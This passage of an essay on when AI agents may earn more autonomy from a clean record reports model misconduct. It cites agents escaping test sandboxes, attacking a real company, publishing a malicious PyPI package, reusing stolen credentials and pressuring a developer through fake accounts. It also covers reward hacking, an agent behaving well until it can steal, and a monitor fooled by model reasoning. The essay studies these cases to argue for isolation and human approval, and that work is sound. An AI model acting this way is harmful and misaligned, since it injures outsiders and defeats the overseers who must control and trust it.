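Suppose an agent handles n cases without a failure. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. For 500 clean cases, that is about 0.6%.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
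|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may well be much lower. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now expect about 0.2%. But an owner who can't tolerate 60 failures in 10,000 cases needs evidence from more than 500 cases.

An agent's record is still useful after a single failure. With one failure in 500 cases, the limit rises from 0.6% to about 0.9%, and roughly 290 more clean cases bring it back to 0.6%. An owner could use this to decide how long an agent should stay at an earlier stage after a mistake.

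The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 500 cases with no failures found. Evidence also builds up more slowly once the agent has more freedom. Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in its second stage. If physicians check 100 of 1,000 cases and find no failures, they can rule out failure rates above 3%. Finding none in all 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3%.

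Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that, under such schemes, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The usual defence is that continuous review would take up the physicians' time that the system is meant to save. A large enough random sample can also measure the failure rate well, but it doesn't protect the individual patient, since a 10% check has a 90% chance of missing any given harmful prescription.

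### Harm to other people

In the shop, a profit of 30 on mugs partly made up for a loss of 35 on lamps, because both belonged to the same owner. An agent that treats 499 patients well and injures one has not made up for the injury in this way, because the benefits went to other patients.

Counting good results as winnings can also permit absurd risks. Suppose physicians injure 2 in every 1,000 patients with a certain treatment, and an agent has treated 1,000 patients without injuring any. That is two fewer injuries than expected at the physicians' rate, so a rule of gambling only with winnings would let the agent try something on the next two patients that might injure both.

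A defender of staged permission can reply that good results are evidence about the risk to the next patient and needn't offset any harm. The acceptable risk can stay the same for everyone. Refusing all risk would rule out human physicians as well. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea of winnings. A clean record would then justify fewer checks without increasing the harm that the agent is allowed to cause. Acting also doesn't use up evidence, although it does put a surplus at risk.

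A surplus of permitted harm makes more sense when the people who bear the losses also get the gains and have accepted the limit. Error budgets come close to meeting these conditions. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the company's availability target is also part of its contracts with customers. Those customers suffer the outages but also benefit from new features.

Acceptance is harder to establish in medicine. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. State officials answered that they had thoroughly vetted the safety plan, and have since set up a joint working group with the board.

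Liability helps after an injury. For the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm from the system's outputs. Compensation gives the company a reason to be careful, whether the company or an insurer pays it, but it doesn't permit an agent to injure someone who never agreed to the risk.

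### Harms too large for any surplus

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in six runs, across three incidents. The company later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs.

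In each run, the model had to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

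No reserve could have been large enough to cover that upload, because the possible harm had no known limit. The package might have reached far more than 15 systems if PyPI's security software had not removed it, and its effects depended on what each machine contained. No number of earlier successes could therefore have justified letting the agent publish it.

An owner who thinks a dangerous action is worth testing can limit the harm by isolating the test. In a network with no outside connection, a malicious package can reach only machines built for the test. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The isolation makes such a test acceptable, regardless of the agent's record.

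The agent's own view of the stakes is a poor substitute. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. Anthropic later assessed this reasoning as biased. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

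### Easy tasks and hard ones

Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. An agent with that failure rate would have a 98% chance of completing 500 runs without a failure, and an owner looking only at that record might well give it more authority.

The average does not show how much the risk depended on the task. Anthropic later simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, including a task the model could not complete within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was fake. Still, Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. None had combined an impossible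 task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

One response is to keep a separate record for each kind of task. Five hundred successful acne prescriptions would then count towards prescribing more acne creams, but the system would start again under full review if the company added oral drugs. This helps when the owner can see how the tasks differ, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the tests that went wrong looked like ordinary cybersecurity exercises until the model reached the internet.

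Refusals can distort a record too. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to physicians, so the 91% agreement rate covers only that 72%. Reviewers thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. If it does, the additional approvals will be cases that the system would previously have referred, which the 91% rate doesn't cover.

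An agent's record also becomes weaker evidence when its model is replaced with a new version. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, and its successor, Opus 4.8, in 39%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking, but an owner shouldn't assume that a new model is as reliable as the one it replaces.

### Behaving well to gain authority

All this assumes that an agent's failures are mistakes. An agent with a goal its owner doesn't share could behave well until it has enough authority to achieve it.

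Suppose an agent can move up to 100 without approval, and this limit doubles after every 100 clean cases until it reaches 1,600. The owner will shut the agent down after its first theft, so it can steal only once. If it wants as much money as possible and doesn't mind waiting, it should complete 400 clean cases and then steal 1,600. Until then, its record is the same as an honest agent's.

A clean record may even make theft look more likely. Suppose the owner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the agent is reliable, a 49% chance that it is careless, and a 1% chance that it is waiting to steal. A careless agent would almost certainly have failed within 400 cases. If the agent gets through them without a failure, the owner can almost rule out carelessness, and the chance that the agent is waiting to steal rises from 1% to about 2%. Meanwhile, the amount it could steal has grown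 sixteenfold.

One reply is that the owner can make honesty worth more to the agent than stealing. If the agent values each honest case at 5 and expects 100 more, it has 500 to lose by stealing. It would stay honest at a limit of 200 but steal at 1,600. With only 30 cases left before a known end date, it has 150 to lose and would steal the 200. The owner could lower the limit as the end approaches, but seldom knows what an AI agent values, or whether it values anything in this way. It is safer to keep the limit at an amount the owner can afford to lose, however good the agent's record.

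The break-ins are not an example of this strategy, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. There is better evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the models may have noticed they were being evaluated.

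If agents noticed that they were being tested, a good test record would overstate how well they behave elsewhere. But a test record can also understate it, because in Anthropic's simulation, believing that the environment was fake seemed to make models behave worse. Unannounced checks during real work would avoid both problems, as long as the agent can't tell which cases reviewers will see.

An agent can also learn to improve its score without improving its work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged this, then gave it a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models tested never did. Mythos 5 also sometimes argued its way around a rule in training. In 42% of the episodes Anthropic flagged for this, the model argued that the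 tests wouldn't check. The flagged episodes made up only about 2% to 3% of its training, and Anthropic found no sign that the habit grew during training.

The owner can respond by having someone else decide what counts, using evidence that the agent can't write. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 break-in. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. A record based on those flags would have looked almost clean. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

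### Which actions can earn more freedom

An owner can put an action under a surplus rule if four conditions hold:

1. The harm has a unit in which gains really do offset losses, and the people who could lose have accepted the limit.
2. The largest possible harm from the action is known and fits within what remains.
3. Failures become visible before the agent can use the supposed surplus for something else.
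4. Someone other than the agent measures them.

Some actions, such as prescribing acne medication, fail the first condition but can still be permitted in stages. Good results can then justify less checking, but the acceptable risk to each patient stays fixed. The record has to come from similar cases, and the worst outcome has to be mild enough that the owner can learn from a few failures. When a failure would cause a permanent loss, even one failure is unacceptable, and successes with other actions give little evidence about an untried one.

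| Action | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Releasing software that engineers can quickly withdraw | Error budget |
| Testing another hypothesis in a long series | Alpha-wealth |
| Buying stock with a known largest loss | Money surplus |
| Choosing among preapproved acne creams | Staged permission with continuing checks |
| Prescribing a drug outside the approved list | Human approval |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer's data | Human approval |
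| Uploading software to a public registry | Human approval |
| Breaking into a stranger's computer | Flat prohibition |

Human approval is suitable for actions that somebody has the right to authorise and can check beforehand, but actions that neither the agent nor its owner has any right to take should be prohibited outright. The prohibition should apply even when the agent thinks the target is simulated, because in Anthropic's simulation every severely harmful run involved a belief that something was fake. If the owner wants to try such actions in a test environment, a person should set it up and confirm that it is isolated.

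Utah's renewal pilot already combines these controls. The stages apply to an approved list of common drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, so it helps that a hard stop still works if someone has fooled the model.

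Approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent can influence the person who gives it. In the UK test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The person approving an action should therefore see the action itself, such as the code or payment details, and get any supporting evidence from a source the agent can't control.
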